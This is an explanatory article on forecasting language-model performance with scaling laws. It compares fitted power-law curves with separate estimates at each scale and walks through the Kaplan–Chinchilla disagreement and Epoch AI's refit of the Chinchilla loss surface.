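# Fitted scaling curves versus separate estimates at each scale in forecasting AI capabilities

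## Two ways to learn from models already trained

A scaling law is a formula that relates a machine-learning model's performance to its size, its training data or the computation used to train it. Developers of large language models rely on scaling laws because they can rarely afford to train a full-size model more than once. They train a series of smaller models, measure how well each performs, and use the results to predict how a larger model would perform.

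Forecasters can learn from models already trained in two ways. A parametric fit starts from a formula with a few unknown constants and adjusts them to match all the measured models as closely as possible. A per-setting estimate uses only the results at one scale, for instance by averaging a few runs of the same size, and assumes no relation between scales. The parametric fit gives an estimate for any scale, including scales that nobody has run, but the estimate is unreliable if the formula has the wrong shape. Per-setting estimates avoid that error, but they stop at the largest model tested, which is usually smaller than the one the forecaster cares about. The same choice arises for a model's loss, its test scores and its time horizon (the length of task it can complete).

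### Compute, loss and benchmark scores

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that a training run uses, where each operation is a single addition or multiplication. A language model has adjustable numbers called parameters and learns from text split into short pieces called tokens. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimated that running a model forward takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, and that computing the corrections to the parameters takes about 4 more. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes C ≈ 6ND FLOP. For Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, this rule gives 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

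A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on a text is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to each actual next token, so a lower loss means better predictions. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a probability of about 14% for the correct token (as a geometric average), and a loss of 1.8 nats to about 17%.

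A benchmark score is usually the share of questions in a fixed test that a model answers correctly. Chinchilla, for example, averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. Scores are harder to extrapolate than losses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a score with a threshold can change abruptly while the loss falls smoothly, and that a multiple-choice score can reach its ceiling while the loss is still improving.

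### The power law and the loss surface

The usual formula for loss as a function of compute is a power law with a floor:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

Here L(C) is the predicted loss at training compute C. E is the irreducible loss, the floor below which no amount of compute can push the loss under this formula. A sets the size of the excess over E, and the exponent α sets how fast that excess shrinks. Ten times the compute multiplies the excess by 10^(−α). Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, calculate that halving the excess takes 2^(1/α) times the resource, which is about a hundredfold when α is 0.15 and about a millionfold when α is 0.05. They add that a single exponent holds only over a middle range, between a plateau where the model has too little data to do better than a best guess and the floor where the error settles once there is a great deal of data.

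Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced Chinchilla, separated model size from data:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues identify E with the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that would remain for a perfect model. A/N^α is the penalty for a model of finite size, and B/D^β the penalty for training on a finite sample in a finite number of steps. A and B set how large the penalties are, α and β how quickly they fall. (A and α are not the same numbers as in the compute formula, though custom gives them the same letters.)

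The surface reduces to the compute formula when each budget C = 6ND is split between size and data to give the lowest loss, which is called the compute-optimal split. Under this split, N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Both penalties in the surface then shrink as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), which gives the compute formula an exponent of αβ/(α+β). A forecaster who fits loss to compute alone therefore assumes that the next run's developers will divide the budget between parameters and tokens by the same rule as before.

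### From separate averages to fixed formulas

*Ambiguous Fits* (2026) formally describes the parametric procedure, which is to choose a family of functions, find the constants that best match the observed losses, and evaluate the fitted function at a scale larger than any in the data. The opposite approach is to take a plain average. For example, *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) estimates expected loss from five seeds (runs that differ only in their random starting point) before fitting any law.

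Several methods fall between estimating each scale separately and fitting a fixed formula. A forecaster can sort models into bins of similar compute and average within each bin, which assumes only that loss changes little inside a bin. Monotone smoothing assumes that more compute never makes the expected loss worse. Local smoothing uses data from nearby scales in each estimate and assumes that the curve does not bend sharply between them. Some regression methods are more flexible still and can fit curves of almost any shape. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fits loss with a small neural network, on the ground that the two-variable formula of Hoffmann and colleagues has no strong theoretical basis. Fixed formulas with three or five constants are at the far end of the range. Along this range, each estimate draws on more of the data and depends more on the assumption that allows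 it to. A flexible curve avoids committing to a formula, but beyond the largest run its shape depends on how the method extrapolates, which the data do not determine.

Many studies mix the two approaches, and the IsoFLOP curve is the standard example. The experimenter fixes a compute budget, trains models of several sizes with just enough tokens to use it up, and plots final loss against model size. Small models lack capacity and large ones have seen too few tokens, so the points form a U shape with the best size at the bottom. Hoffmann and colleagues used this as one of their three estimation methods, fitting a separate parabola for each of nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Each minimum was therefore estimated independently of the other eight, but predicting the best size for an untried budget required a parametric fit, a power law through all nine minima.

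*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), a study of models that produce text by diffusion instead of one token after another, shows how much can depend on that step. Its nine budgets end at 10^21 FLOP. From them it projects that an existing model, which had used 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP on 8 billion parameters and 2.3 trillion tokens, should have had 15 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens. The measured valleys alone could not support advice about a budget 110 times the largest of them. *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) takes some care to distinguish measured results from inferred ones. Inside its grid, runs on either side bracket the best model size, while for its smallest and largest models, just outside the budget range, it infers near-optimality from the fitted surface.

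### Bias, variance and pooling

Imagine that a forecaster could repeat the whole exercise many times, training the small models afresh each time and forecasting the same large run. The average squared error of the forecast would split into parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the average forecast and the true expected loss. Variance measures how far individual forecasts scatter around their average. Noise is the random variation of the large run's loss around its expected value, which would remain even if the forecaster knew that value exactly.

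Pooling reduces variance because a curve fitted to many runs lets their errors partly cancel, whereas a per-setting estimate from one run includes all of that run's noise. More runs at the scales already covered reduce the variance further, but they don't reduce specification bias, the error that comes from a wrong functional form (the shape of the formula before anyone fits its constants). If the formula is wrong, even unlimited small runs make the forecast more precise without correcting that error.

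### A constructed example

The numbers in this example are invented. Let x = log10(C/10^18), where C is compute in FLOP, so each increase of 1 in x is a tenfold increase in compute. Suppose the true loss is 1.8 + 1.2·10^(−0.15x), and a forecaster measures it without noise at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The forecaster then fits a pure power law, which has no floor, by drawing the best straight line through the logarithm of the loss against x. The last row is the forecast.

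| x | Training compute (FLOP) | True loss | Separate estimate | Power law without floor | Error of the power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^18 | 3.000 | 3.000 | 2.963 | −1.2% |
| 1 | 10^19 | 2.650 | 2.650 | 2.683 | +1.3% |
| 2 | 10^20 | 2.401 | 2.401 | 2.429 | +1.2% |
| 3 | 10^21 | 2.226 | 2.226 | 2.199 | −1.2% |
| 6 | 10^24 | 1.951 | 2.226 (last value carried forward) | 1.632 | −16% |

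Over a thousandfold range of compute, the wrong formula is never off by more than 1.3%. After another factor of a thousand, it predicts 1.63 when the true value is 1.95. The prediction is even below 1.8, the floor that no model in this invented world could reach. The fitted exponent is also wrong, 0.043 instead of 0.15, because the straight line has no separate term for the floor, and this distorts its slope. The same distortion occurs in practice, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* warns that leaving out the irreducible loss can easily understate exponents by more than a factor of two. The four separate estimates are exactly right where the forecaster measured. Carrying the last one forward to x = 6 gives 2.23, which is 14% too high, so in this example not extrapolating is about as inaccurate as extrapolating with the wrong formula, but in the opposite direction.

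Noise in the measurements would give little warning. With evenly spaced scales and a straight-line fit in logarithms, the forecast is a weighted sum of the measured log-losses. At x = 6 the weights on the four runs are −1.1, −0.2, 0.7 and 1.6. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) gives the general result that errors at the ends of the fitted range affect the forecast most, while with K scales an error at the centre shifts the line by only 1/K of the error. If the runs have independent noise of equal size, the random error of the fitted line at x = 6 is about 2.1 times the noise of one run, where 2.1 is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

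With 1% noise per run, the standard error of the forecast is 2.1%, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 1.57 to 1.70. The true value and the floor both lie far outside it. A hundred repeats at each of the four scales would make the interval ten times narrower, but it would still be centered around 1.63. Zhao and Ren draw a forecast band that widens with distance and label it as conditional on the floor and the power-law form. Readers can easily miss that condition when someone quotes only the interval.

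Adding the floor to the formula removes the bias but increases the random error. By a first-order calculation, a three-constant fit of the correct form has a random error at x = 6 of about 5.1 times the noise of one run, because changes in the floor, the amplitude and the exponent can offset one another. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the same point about real fits: an error in the floor can distort the exponent. With 1% noise per run, the correct form is still much better, with a typical error of 5% against 16% for the formula without the floor. When the noise approaches 4%, the two have roughly equal errors. A simpler wrong formula can therefore be defensible when data are noisy and the extrapolation is short, though few people who leave out the floor justify it by such a calculation.

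Laws without a floor are also used in research. Kaplan and colleagues fitted them to language models and found no sign of deviation at the upper end of their data, but wrote that the trends "must eventually level off", since natural language has non-zero entropy. They estimated where from the point beyond which their compute law and data law contradict each other. This is at about 10^4 petaflop/s-days, or 9 × 10^23 FLOP, and a loss near 1.7 nats per token, though these values are uncertain by a factor of ten either way. *Likelihood-Based Diffusion Language Models* (2023) later fitted a power law without a floor to the minima of its IsoFLOP curves, for budgets between 10^16 and 10^19 FLOP. Omitting the floor may do no harm over so short a range, but the good fit there cannot show whether it would do harm at larger budgets.

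### Testing a curve outside its data

Cross-validation, a common check, hides some of the runs at random and predicts them from the rest. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that this tests something close to interpolation, or prediction between measured scales, because each hidden run has fitted runs on both sides of it on every axis. The paper notes that scaling laws are used in practice for extrapolation, which is prediction beyond those scales. A backtest is closer to this use because the forecaster fits the curve only to smaller or earlier models, then scores it on larger or later ones.

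In the constructed example, if we hide the run at x = 1 and fit the floorless law to the other three, the prediction misses the hidden value by 1.8%. If we hide the run at x = 3 instead, it misses by 3.9%. The larger miss reflects the bend in the true curve, but only faintly, and it understates the 16% error three steps out. With run-to-run noise of 2%, a forecaster couldn't tell that miss from bad luck. The pattern of the misses also gives evidence of the bend. In the table, the fitted line is too low at both ends and too high in the middle, which should make a forecaster suspect that the law has the wrong shape.

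*Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) found the same gap in real learning curves, where the constants that best fit the observed part of a curve did not always extrapolate best. It argued for judging scaling laws by extrapolation error. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) marks fitted and held-out points with different symbols in every plot, so readers can see how much of each curve has been tested.

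Forecasts can be very accurate in backtests. *Predict before you train* (2026) studied models that learn from jets, the sprays of particles produced by high-energy collisions. It fitted its law to 136 combinations of compute budget and model size, none above 3 × 10^18 FLOP, then predicted five later runs at up to 113 times that compute. The largest error was 0.66% and the average was 0.26%. This is good evidence for one formula on one kind of data over two further orders of magnitude of compute. A forecast for a run at 10^22 FLOP would again be an extrapolation, supported only by the earlier success.

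Error bars on a backtest can leave out some sources of uncertainty. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) resampled its held-out runs 10,000 times while keeping the fitted laws fixed, and states that the resulting intervals don't include uncertainty from training seeds or from the fitting.

### How much practice varies

In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling. Of these, 45 quantified a scaling law, but only 28 described how they fitted the curve and 19 supplied analysis code. Where papers gave the number of data points behind a law, it ranged from 4 to several hundred and was mostly under 50. Li and colleagues judged that most papers did not report validating the law in any meaningful way, and they found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude beyond the data a law stays accurate. They also advise against the very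 common shortcut of taking logarithms and fitting a straight line, because it changes the distribution of the errors and gives more weight to errors at small values.

They then refitted laws to three collections of runs, changing one decision at a time, and every decision they tried affected the result. One decision was which tokens-per-parameter ratios (D/N) to include. A common rule of thumb puts the optimal ratio at about 20. For budgets above 10^22 FLOP, the fitted optimum was below 18 when they kept only runs with a ratio of 18 or less, and above 22 when they kept only runs with a ratio of 22 or more. The extrapolated optimum therefore depended on which ratios they had chosen to include, even with the same formula.

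Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, gathered losses from 485 published models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to them. They report that runs which differ only in their random initialization can differ in loss by up to 4%, and they take about 4% as the best accuracy one should expect of a scaling law. Typical noise is smaller, but 4% is three times the largest miss inside the range in the constructed example. Not extrapolating at all, by assuming that the target model will be no better than the best small one (the carried-forward estimate in the table), gave an average error of 18% across the model families.

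Fitted laws can do worse than that. For OPT, a family of models with up to 175 billion parameters, Choshen and colleagues took the size constants from another study and predicted the largest model from smaller ones. The error was 37% when they started from 8.7 billion parameters, 25% from 13 billion and 15% from 30 billion.

Choshen and colleagues advise training at least five models, and spending money on more sizes rather than on repeated seeds of one size. If the formula is right, this is efficient, because each new size helps to fit the curve and average out the noise. But without repeated runs to measure the noise separately, a forecaster can hardly tell a bend in the true curve from one unlucky model. Choshen and colleagues found such a model in the Pythia family, where a single 2.8-billion-parameter run distorted the predictions and cross-validation failed to detect it. They also say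 that some of the errors they observed may come from a wrong functional form, and note that the standard one has, with few exceptions, gone uncontested since it was proposed.

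## Poorly tuned small models and the dispute over optimal model size

Two influential studies fitted scaling laws to find the compute-optimal split between model size (N) and training data (D), and they disagreed. Both described the best model size as a power of compute, N ∝ C^a. Because compute is proportional to N times D, the best amount of data grows as C^(1−a), so a single exponent determines the split. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues put the exponent at 0.73, which means that model size should grow much faster than data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues put it at about 0.50, which means that the two should grow equally. For a thousandfold increase in compute, the earlier law implies a model 155 times larger trained on 6.5 times as much text, while the later law implies increasing each about 32 times.

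The earlier law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Hoffmann and colleagues then used their own law to build Chinchilla, which outperformed larger models with a similar compute budget. Later work has also favoured the 2022 result. It remained unclear why the first study had gone wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate, which controls the size of each correction to the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during training, and Kaplan and colleagues had not matched this decay to the length of each run.

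### Retracing the gap

In 2024, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues used more than 900 training runs to trace the sources of the disagreement in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, at twelve compute budgets, from 1.25 × 10^16 to 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP. They estimated the best size at each budget separately, using an IsoFLOP curve, and then fitted a power law to the twelve estimates. They first reproduced the procedure of Kaplan and colleagues, then changed it step by step. The last column of the table extrapolates each version to Chinchilla's budget, about 23,000 times the largest budget they measured.

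| Procedure | Exponent a (95% interval) | Best tokens-per-parameter ratio across the budgets | Best size at 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues reproduced | 0.835 (0.82–0.85) | 8 to 1,536 | 3 trillion |
| Last layer counted | 0.706 (0.69–0.72) | 9 to 232 | 787 billion |
| Warmup corrected | 0.602 (0.59–0.62) | 7 to 50 | 292 billion |
| Cosine decay matched to each run | 0.571 (0.56–0.59) | 10 to 39 | 183 billion |
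| Optimizer tuned for each size, no decay | 0.497 (0.49–0.50) | 14 to 16 | 77 billion |

The last layer of a language model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out when they counted parameters and compute. In the models that Porian and colleagues trained, leaving it out excludes 8% of the largest model but 94% of the smallest, so the smallest model's runs appear to use about one-sixteenth of the compute they actually used.

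Warmup is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate climbs to its full value. Kaplan and colleagues fixed it at 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. At small budgets, the warmup was about as long as the best training run, or longer. Small models had to train on extra text to finish the warmup, so the best model at a small budget came out smaller than it should have. The correction set the warmup to one token per parameter.

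The fourth row tests the explanation that Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed. Matching the decay to each run lowered the exponent only from 0.602 to 0.571, and the final row reaches 0.497 with no decay. The last correction changed three settings of the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters: the learning rate, the batch size (how much text the model processes between updates) and β2, a constant that controls how heavily the optimizer smooths its record of past gradients. With the original batch of about 524,000 tokens, the best small models received only a few hundred updates.

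Kaplan and colleagues had noticed the batch-size problem, and they got the familiar exponent of 0.73 by applying a theoretical adjustment for it to their raw exponent of 0.88. When Porian and colleagues tuned the settings but kept the two earlier mistakes, the uncounted layer and the long warmup, they got 0.717. Tuning therefore lowers the exponent by a little over 0.1 whether it is done before or after the other two corrections.

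### The same power law with different inputs

All five rows use the same formula and differ only in the twelve estimates it was fitted to. Errors in those estimates did not show up in the quality of the fit. R², the share of variation that the line accounts for, was 0.999 for the version that predicted 3 trillion parameters and 0.997 for the version that predicted 77 billion. The 95% interval around the 3 trillion figure ran from 3 to 4 trillion, but it covered only uncertainty in locating each minimum, not errors in the procedure that produced the minima.

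The exponent is the slope of the line, which changes only if the estimates are wrong by different factors at different scales. The exponents and sizes in the table imply that the first and last lines cross near 10^19 FLOP, close to the top of the measured range, so the separate estimates at the largest budgets were nearly right. At the smallest budget, the first procedure gives a best size about a tenth of the tuned one. Errors in the smallest models therefore changed the slope, and extrapolating the line led to a roughly fortyfold error in size.

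Like specification bias, this error does not shrink with more runs of the same kind, but it can occur even when the functional form is correct. The two can also occur together. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) rewrote the loss surface of Hoffmann and colleagues using a parameter count that excludes the embeddings, the numbers that represent each vocabulary token. They then simulated training curves for 20 models ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, the range that Kaplan and colleagues had studied, and fitted a power law to the best ones. The exponent was 0.74 with the published constants and 0.78 with constants that the research institute Epoch AI had refitted to correct errors in the original fit.

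Although the optimal model size follows a power law in compute when measured in total parameters, their algebra shows that it does not when measured in non-embedding parameters. With the refitted constants, the local exponent is about 0.76 for the smallest models, peaks at about 0.98 near 2 million non-embedding parameters, and falls to 0.51 for very large models. A power law fitted to non-embedding parameters over small models therefore gives a misleading exponent.

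The same simulation explains most of a second disagreement, over how fast loss falls with compute, C. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as C^(−0.057), whereas in the refitted surface the loss above the floor falls as C^(−0.178). After the recount, and with the floor left out of the formula, the simulated loss falls as C^(−0.069).

Pearce and Song also trained five very small models, of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. They got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. When they counted all parameters but used one learning rate for every model size, the exponent rose from 0.49 to 0.58. These runs used about a thousandth of the compute of the 900-run study and did not address warmup, but their results support that study's finding that both tuning and the way parameters are counted affect the exponent.

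### How much tuning small models need

In their survey, Li and colleagues found that scaling laws fitted to models of 100 million parameters or fewer were unreliable. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Nicholas Lourie and three co-authors argue that the cause is poor tuning and that the laws exist at much smaller sizes. They fitted the loss surface to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, used models of 67 and 134 million for validation and kept models of 268 million for the final test. At each size they tried random configurations of seven training settings, including learning rate, batch size and weight decay, with more than 800 configurations at each of the four smallest sizes.

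The team then checked what a forecaster would have found with less tuning. With 4 configurations per scale, the best losses showed no scaling law. With 16, they were still too noisy for a reliable fit. With 64, a law was clearly visible but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. This many runs are feasible with small models because, when data grow in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of size. One run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

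Small models need more tries because a smaller share of their configurations are good. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. (Bits per character is the loss per character of text, using base-2 logarithms.) Four random tries would therefore include at least one such configuration 28% of the time at 4 million parameters and 73% of the time at 134 million. Even a margin of 0.1 is loose, since the final law's typical error on the 268-million-parameter models was about 0.0045.

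*Small-Scale Experiments* also derives how quickly a random search approaches the best possible loss. Ignoring run-to-run noise, the expected gap after M configurations shrinks as M^(−2/γ), where γ is the number of settings, or combinations of settings, that effectively matter. An expected gap that takes 100 configurations to reach when γ is 2 takes about 14 when γ is 1 and about 860 when γ is 3. In the team's measurements, γ fell towards 1 as models grew.

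Poor tuning only raises a measured loss, whereas ordinary noise can raise or lower it. The increase is largest in the smallest models, so the fitted curve is too steep and the forecast for a large model is too optimistic. In the constructed example of the previous section, the smallest run had a weight of −1.1 in the forecast for 10^24 FLOP. If only that run's loss were 5% too high, the forecast would be about 5% too low.

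One of the team's results seems to conflict with both 2024 papers. Six different ways of counting parameters all produced a reasonable law, while in the earlier work the choice of count changed the exponent for the best model size by 0.13 to 0.25. The likely reason is that the team's law predicts loss, while the exponent describes model size. A loss formula with five adjustable constants can probably be fitted to any of the counts and still predict loss well, but the exponent depends directly on how size is counted.

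### What a separate estimate assumes

Per-setting estimates appear to need no assumptions, and for a narrow question this is true. The measured loss of a model at 10^18 FLOP is a fact about one training procedure at one scale. But forecasters usually want the best loss, or the best size, that a developer could achieve at that scale. The measurement then contains two errors:

best loss found = best possible loss + search gap + noise

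Treating the left side as the best possible loss assumes that the search gap is small. Comparing scales also assumes that the gap is about the same at each scale, but the evidence above shows that it can shrink considerably as model size increases. Averaging repeated runs of one bad configuration reduces the noise but does not change the gap.

Still, this assumption is easier to check than the shape of a curve. A forecaster can try more configurations at the same scale and see whether the best loss keeps falling, whereas checking a curve's shape far from the data requires a larger model. *Small-Scale Experiments* proposes a more formal check. Near the optimum, the best losses from a random search should follow a known distribution, and if they do not, the search has probably missed the optimum. The assumption also becomes safer with scale, which helps because few developers could afford 256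 tries at full size. Porian and colleagues note that in large models the last layer is a negligible share of the total, a fixed warmup is short relative to the run, and the settings matter less.

A forecaster might save effort by learning from small models how the best settings change with size. Porian and colleagues did this for the last row of the table. They ran 642 small training runs, fitted power laws for batch size and learning rate to models of up to 108 million parameters, and used those laws to choose the settings for every model up to 901 million. The tuning that corrected their separate estimates therefore came from a parametric fit. The fitted settings held up at the largest size, where twelve other combinations of learning rate and batch size all gave a higher loss.

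The researchers had tuned their models at 20 tokens per parameter, the optimal ratio under the law of Hoffmann and colleagues, so their result risked being circular. To check, they estimated what ideal tuning at every ratio would have given, using the eight smaller budgets for which they had enough data. The exponent fell from 0.483 to 0.457, further from the value Kaplan and colleagues had reported.

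*Small-Scale Experiments* attempted the harder task of predicting the loss of every good configuration from its size, data and settings together. Its simplest model assumed that the settings have the same effect at every scale. Others let the best settings change with scale, let the loss become more or less sensitive to the settings, or allowed both. All of these models did better than ignoring the settings. But on the 268-million-parameter models, letting the best settings change reduced the error, letting the sensitivity change increased it, and allowing both made almost no difference. The ranking also depended on details such as the starting point of the fitting procedure. Having found no consistent gain, the paper tuned each scale independently. It suggests that little variation remains to be modelled at larger scales, where the settings matter less. These results are compatible with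 the success of the simpler power laws for batch size and learning rate, which had to locate only the best settings, not predict the loss of all the others.

### How far well-tuned small models can reach

Thorough tuning does not remove the statistical limits on extrapolation. The successful test in *Small-Scale Experiments* extrapolated from 34 to 268 million parameters, a factor of 8 in size and about 64 in compute. To test longer extrapolations, the paper also fitted the law to several independent samples, each with 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger sizes. At large enough sizes, a forecast depends almost entirely on the estimated irreducible loss, which varied widely between samples because the small models' losses were too far above it to pin it down.

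The tuned runs of Porian and colleagues have the same weakness. Their fitted loss floor was 2.01 nats, but it fell to 1.78 when they included one more low-budget measurement and to 1.68 when they included two. A further run at 8 × 10^19 FLOP, about three times their largest budget, landed close to all three curves. But at Chinchilla's budget the curves give losses between about 2.25 and 2.40, and the data near 10^19 FLOP can hardly settle which curve is right.

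This uncertainty can change a design decision. The transformer, the standard architecture for language models, contains layers that normalize its signals, and designers can put them before each main block (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm). *Small-Scale Experiments* compared the two at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, and pre-norm scaled better throughout that range. In extrapolations with a separate floor for each design, post-norm eventually overtook pre-norm, but with one floor for both, pre-norm stayed ahead. The paper preferred pre-norm, partly because it did better in the range with data and because post-norm was harder to tune at every stage.

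## Three readings of the Chinchilla training runs

The Chinchilla paper estimated the best model size in three ways from overlapping sets of training runs, more than 400 models in all, so it shows how much the choice of method matters when the data are nearly the same. Later papers call the methods Approaches 1, 2 and 3; plainer names are the envelope method, the parabola method and the surface fit. If N* is the best model size for a compute budget C, and N* ∝ C^a, all three methods put a near one half, at 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 respectively. At the budget of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, the envelope method gave a best size of 67 billion parameters and the surface fit gave 40 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same budget to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters.

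### Envelope, parabolas and surface

The envelope method uses losses from throughout each training run. Hoffmann and colleagues trained each model size four times, over lengths that differed by up to a factor of 16, and let the learning rate decay over the full length of each run. They smoothed and interpolated the loss curves to get a loss at every amount of compute within each run. At 1,500 compute values, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, they picked the run with the lowest loss and noted its model size and the tokens it had seen. These points form the lower edge, or envelope, of the curves, and the researchers fitted power laws to them. Every point came from the last 15% of a run, because a run whose learning rate is still high has a worse loss than a shorter run that has finished. The 1,500 points provide less evidence than the same number of independent points would, since neighbouring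 points often come from the same run.

The parabola method, called IsoFLOP, uses only final losses. At each of the nine compute budgets, it fits a parabola with its own three constants to loss against the logarithm of model size. The minimum of each parabola is a separate estimate of the best size for that budget. Estimating the best size for Gopher's compute then required extrapolating a power law through the nine minima to 192 times the largest budget.

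For the surface fit, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the five constants of L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β jointly to the final losses from both experiments, without making separate estimates at each scale. They measured errors in the logarithm of the loss with a Huber function, which grows quadratically for small errors but only linearly for large ones, so that a few bad runs cannot dominate the fit. Their optimizer could stop in a local minimum, so they ran it from a grid of starting points and kept the best result.

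### The best split on a fitted surface

The surface predicts a loss for any pair of N and D, and a short calculation then gives the best pair for a budget. With C = 6ND fixed, D equals C/(6N), and the loss depends on N alone:

L = E + A/N^α + B·(6N/C)^β

A larger N reduces the size penalty and increases the data penalty. The loss is lowest where the two effects balance, which is where the derivative with respect to N is zero. Multiplying that condition by N gives

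αA/N^α = βB/D^β

so at the best split the two penalties are equal once each is multiplied by its exponent. Replacing D by C/(6N) again and solving for N gives

N* = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

The same steps give D* ∝ C^(α/(α+β)), and the best tokens-per-parameter ratio is

D*/N* = (C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β)) / G²

If α and β are equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every budget, and if α is larger, the ratio rises with compute. The exponent of N* depends only on α and β, but the level of the line also depends on A and B, so a forecaster needs every constant except the floor E to recommend a size.

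### The replication by Epoch AI

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat the surface fit. DeepMind never released the raw results, as *Practical Scaling Laws* notes, so the Epoch AI team recovered 245 runs from a published scatter plot by reading the position and colour of each dot. The colour scale had 256 shades, which limited the accuracy of the losses to about 0.01. The team excluded five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter and unusually high losses, and fitted the same formula to the other 240.

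The table shows the best split at Chinchilla's budget of about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, calculated from the original constants and from the refitted ones. The original constants appear twice because the paper printed rounded values and its source file contained more precise ones.

| Constants | E | A | B | α | β | Best size | Best tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as printed | 1.69 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
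| Original, unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Refitted by Epoch AI | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 2085.43 | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 73 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

Besiroglu and colleagues give about 70 tokens per parameter for the original fit and about 20 for theirs. Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla at 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the envelope and parabola methods and with the refitted surface, but not with their own surface fit. The refitted exponent a is 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018.

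The original surface also described the runs poorly. With the printed constants, its error was larger than the refitted surface's on 90% of them. Its reported 80% interval for a, from 0.454 to 0.455, was far too narrow; Besiroglu and colleagues calculated one about 50 times wider. Because the width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, matching the original precision would take about 50² × 240, or 600,000, training runs, while Hoffmann and colleagues had somewhat over 400.

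Two mistakes explain all this. The simpler one is rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 10^11 tokens. The other is that Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the error over the runs instead of adding it up, which made it hundreds of times smaller. The optimizer stops once its progress falls below a preset threshold, so it stopped before the constants reached their best values. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this mistake. It also produced the narrow intervals. Hoffmann and colleagues had refitted the surface to 100 random samples of the runs to see how much the exponent varied, but the optimizer hardly moved from its starting point, so nearly every sample gave the same exponent.

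Rounding explains most of the poor fit, but not most of the error in the recommended number of tokens per parameter. On the log-likelihood scale that Besiroglu and colleagues used, where higher is better, the printed constants score 562, the unrounded ones 838 and the refitted ones 880. The unrounded constants fit nearly as well as the refitted ones but imply about three times as many tokens per parameter. For Chinchilla itself, the unrounded constants predict a loss of 1.92 nats, of which 0.14 comes from limited data and 0.09 from limited model size. The refitted constants predict a similar loss, 1.97 nats, but attribute about 0.08 to each. A developer who relied on the unrounded constants would therefore have shifted compute from parameters to tokens.

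Chinchilla's success could not have exposed the mistake, because it showed only that 70 billion parameters were better than 280 billion, and the methods disagreed over the range from 40 to 70 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues chose the upper end partly for practical reasons. IsoFLOP curves are nearly flat around their minimum. On the refitted surface, a model of 40 billion parameters with the same compute would have had a loss only 0.003 nats above the best possible, which is equivalent to wasting about 11% of the compute. In *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models*, the best model size grows from about 2.5 million parameters at 3 × 10^15 FLOP to about 700 million at 10^19, so the best ratio falls from about 80 tokens per parameter to 3.4. Yet using a ratio of 20 for every model kept the loss within 1% of the best fitted loss throughout that range.

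The refitted result also changes little when the models' parameter counts are calculated differently. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper do not match the model dimensions printed beside them. A standard formula gives counts lower by 7.4% on average and by up to 15.2%. They refitted the surface with the reported counts, the standard formula's counts, and counts from another formula that nearly reproduces the reported ones. The best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter each time.

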